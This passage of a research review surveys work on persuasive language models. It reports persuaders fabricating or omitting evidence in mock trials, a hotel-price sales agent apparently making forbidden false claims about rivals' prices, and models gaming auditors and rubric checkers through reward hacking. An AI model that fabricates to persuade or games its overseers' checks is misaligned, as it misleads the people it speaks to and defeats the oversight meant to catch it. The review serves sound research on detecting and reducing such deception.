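In the trial of Ackerman and Gutteridge, a persuader trained with the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games invented no note or surveillance video in its first two speeches. It relied on the hidden clothes, the defendants' false denials and Gutteridge's remark on arrest, and the juror's belief rose from 0.1 to 0.35 and then to 0.82. This is encouraging because it means the persuader could win this case without fabricating anything. But neither speech mentions Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she had carried the bag into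 the front room herself. Leaving out inconvenient evidence isn't penalized because it isn't one of the 11 strategies.

A harsher rule would make lying riskier. *Verification Required* (2026) describes a persuasion game in which the listener can verify some of the persuader's claims, and a single lie caught by a perfect check reduces the persuasion score to zero. Suppose an honest speech shifts belief by 0.5 and adding a lie raises that to 0.7. If checks catch half of such lies, lying scores 0.35 on average, less than honesty. The rule deters lying in this case as long as checks catch more than 29 percent of the lies. It is a weaker deterrent when the honest case is weak. If honesty would score only 0.1 and an uncaught lie 0.6, a lie caught half the time still scores 0.3 on average, so the persuader does better by lying.

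### Teaching the persuader what is false

If fabrication came mainly from confusion about the case file, training a persuader to tell real evidence from invented evidence should reduce it. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding such training while keeping the reward for belief shift. They showed the persuader the trial up to the point of a fabrication and had it classify a statement as true or false.

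Half the statements were true, either items from the file or paraphrases of them. The false ones were either fabrications from earlier games or real items in which GPT-5.4-mini had changed one detail. The altered items mattered because the fabrications averaged about 10 words and the real items about 33, so without them a persuader could have passed by judging length.

After this training, the persuaders detected fabrications almost perfectly, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as persuaders trained without it. Penalised persuaders used far fewer misaligned strategies but did not become significantly better at detecting fabrications. Being able to detect a false claim does not make a persuader less likely to use it if the reward is the same either way.

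The knowledge may still be useful. The lesson affected the weights only a quarter as much as the persuasion reward did, and the comparison did not include a persuader trained with both the lesson and the penalty. That combination seems the most promising, since a persuader penalised for fabrications could use its ability to recognise them to avoid them.

### Penalising the listener's false beliefs

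Abdulhai and colleagues instead penalized deception according to how far a conversation moved the buyer's beliefs about a house away from the truth. In principle, this penalty could also apply to a seller who misleads without stating a falsehood. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models with several methods and rewards.

| Training | Success | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 0.53 | 0.49 |
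| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reward for success (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Reward for success and low deception (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Reward for low deception (KTO) | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Reward for low deception (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

KTO trains a model on examples marked as desirable or undesirable. The last row shows the paper's main result, a 77.6 percent reduction in deception compared with ordinary instruction tuning. Abdulhai and colleagues say performance was not significantly sacrificed, but success fell by about a quarter.

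Honesty may not have caused that fall in success, because the model rewarded only for success did just as badly. This suggests that something about the training reduced success whatever the reward was. Since the method did not raise success even when it rewarded nothing else, it cannot show how much success a model loses by being honest. Adding a reward for success barely changed deception, since the two KTO models with a deception penalty are almost identical in the table.

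Training on filtered dialogues best balanced honesty and persuasion, halving deception with almost no loss in success. The effect of clean examples did not last in the courtroom experiment, but that persuader was later trained on belief shift. A developer who can accept a model's existing persuasiveness may do better to stop after the clean examples.

### Rewarding the right verdict

A developer could instead reward arguments for leading to the truth rather than for persuading. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* describes how this can work for factual claims. One model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a scorer gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1. A fixed formula uses these scores to adjust the claim's own strength, which starts at a neutral 0.5. The verdict is "false" if the claim's final strength is at or below one third, "true" if it is at or above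 two thirds, and "uncertain" in between.

The argument writer earns 100 points when the strength falls in the correct range, and less the further it falls outside. If the claim is true and its strength is v, the reward below two thirds is

reward = 300 × v − 100

A true claim that ends at 0.5 therefore earns 50 points, and one that ends at 0 loses 100.

Training the argument writer this way had little effect on accuracy, and most of the improvement came from training the scorer to judge arguments better. On a test set with equal numbers of true, false and uncertain claims, training the writer raised accuracy from 58.5 to 59.1 percent, while training the scorer instead raised it to 67.7 percent. On real-world claims that fact-checkers had examined, accuracy averaged over the three verdicts rose from 40.6 to 42.6 percent with the writer trained and to 46.0 percent with the scorer trained. Training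 both did slightly worse than training the scorer alone.

Arguments that lead to a correct verdict can also be unsound. The system does not tie its arguments to retrieved evidence, so an invented study that supports a true claim can earn the full reward. Wang and colleagues note that a flawed reward can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Rewarding correct verdicts removes the incentive to lie for a false conclusion, an important gain over rewarding belief shift, but a developer would still need to check the reasons separately.

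### A sales agent with a patched reward

Commercial developers rarely have a correct verdict to reward, so they combine several imperfect signals. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, describe an agent for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, that telephones hotel managers and persuades them to lower their room prices. The main reward comes from a preference model trained on 6,632 examples. A language-model judge and a set of automatic rules then adjust it. If E is their combined adjustment, limited to between −100 and 100, and the preference score is positive,

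reward = preference score × (1 + E / 100)

When the preference score is negative, the plus sign becomes a minus, so breaking a rule always makes a bad reply worse.

The judge deducts 5 points for ignoring an angry manager, 20 for offering services outside the agent's role, and 30 for treating silence as agreement. A reply with a preference score of 2 and a 20-point deduction earns 1.6, still more than a reply with a score of 1.5 and no deductions. No deduction can turn a positive reward negative, which keeps training stable but lets a sufficiently appealing reply make up for a broken rule.

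In a live test on 9,653 conversations, the agent reached agreement on 25.3 percent of its price requests, compared with 19.3 percent for the company's existing system. This is rare evidence of persuasion training working on real people with money at stake. But the existing system was of a different kind, so the test does not show how much the judge and rules contributed. Better evidence of their contribution comes from three experts who rated 30 conversations, giving the agent an average of 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for a version trained with GRPO.

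Zeng and colleagues patch the reward when they notice a failure. For example, they added a rule against the internal term "work-order" after the agent used it with hotels. This suits failures that are easy to see, but when a manager lowers a price because of a false claim about the market, the result looks like a success.

The published examples show how this could happen. Under its instructions, the agent knows only the target price and the current price, and must not fabricate information. Yet in a reply presented as better than the human-written answer, it tells an e-sports hotel that several nearby rivals "have already lowered prices". The task may imply that rivals charge less, but not that they have just cut their prices. In the preference data, annotators chose a similar line over a plain request for the same price. The published version of the judge's instructions has no deduction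 for false claims about the market, so the preference model may have taught the agent to make claims that the agent's instructions forbid.

### When the auditor becomes the target

Most of the penalties described so far rely on a model to detect misconduct, and a persuader can learn to evade detection instead of behaving better. The half-blind auditor in the worked example missed fabrications at random. Suppose instead that it always catches invented witnesses and always misses invented dates. At λ = 0.3, a false date earns the full 0.2, while a false witness loses a net 0.1. Training would replace invented witnesses with invented dates, and the auditor would detect almost no fabrication.

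Wei and colleagues' auditor is directly exposed to this pressure, because the penalised persuaders were trained against its verdicts. But the students' check of those verdicts included penalised persuaders halfway through training, which is somewhat reassuring.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of such gaming in medical and scientific answers rather than persuasive arguments. They trained models against a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for each question. A language model decided which criteria an answer met, and three stronger models checked its decisions. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three stronger models rejected.

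With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the exploitation rate on medical questions rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. Before training, the same checker had agreed with the stronger models on 83 percent of medical criteria, so a checker's accuracy on ordinary text is weak evidence of its accuracy on text that a model has learned to write for it. With a stronger checker, the exploitation rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent and did not climb.

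Both checkers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. A persuader could exploit each of these mistakes. For instance, if it were asked to support a figure with a source, it could name a real organisation that has published on payday lending but never reported that figure.

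A stronger checker did not fix the rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred answers from the medical model trained with the stronger checker to the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of questions, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

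Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent rewarded correctness or avoiding a fault. Their evidence is correlational, but the explanation is plausible and would apply to arguments. "Gives specific evidence" and "answers an objection" are easy criteria to write, but a made-up statistic about borrowers losing their homes could satisfy the first. Listing all the ways an argument can mislead is much harder.

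Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, an answer can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. If "every figure has a real source" is worth 4 points and six easier criteria are worth 1 each, a draft with a false figure can score 6 out of 10, while an honest draft that meets only one of the easier criteria scores 5. Developers can instead group criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets all of them.
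- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a changing selection of the criteria at each step, which makes it harder to tailor answers to a fixed list. It cannot help with a fault that is missing from the full list.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.
- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge, so that they can see when a model begins to exploit them and test ways of detecting it.

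Mahmoud and colleagues also found a low-compute signal for when to stop training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked. With the weak checker, the training reward kept rising well past that point, so it didn't show when to stop. Nobody seems to have tried this signal on an argument-writing model.

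### Questions with no verdict to reward

The remedies that worked best depended on a record of the truth. Wei and colleagues had a case file, Abdulhai and colleagues had a list of the house's features, and the claim-checking system had labelled verdicts. That system's developers excluded opinions from its test set of balanced verdicts, partly by removing any claim that contained the word "should", which would have ruled out "Governments should ban payday loans".

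A developer could supply part of the missing record by giving the persuader a folder of sources on payday lending and penalizing it for every factual claim the folder does not support. The auditor would then have something to check claims against, as it did in the trials. The persuader would also lose points for true claims drawn from elsewhere, so the folder would need to be large, or the persuader would need a way to add to it. An opponent with the same folder could point out what the persuader had left out. Neither the case file nor the auditor exposed such omissions in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

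This would cover the premises but not the conclusion. Two honest writers can agree on how many borrowers fall into debt and still disagree about a ban, because they weigh the borrowers' freedom against their protection differently. Labelling the claim "uncertain" would not solve the problem either, because the claim-checking system would then reward arguments that leave the claim's strength near the middle. That is a reasonable goal for a model that writes both sides, but a persuader assigned to argue for the ban would lose points for doing it well.
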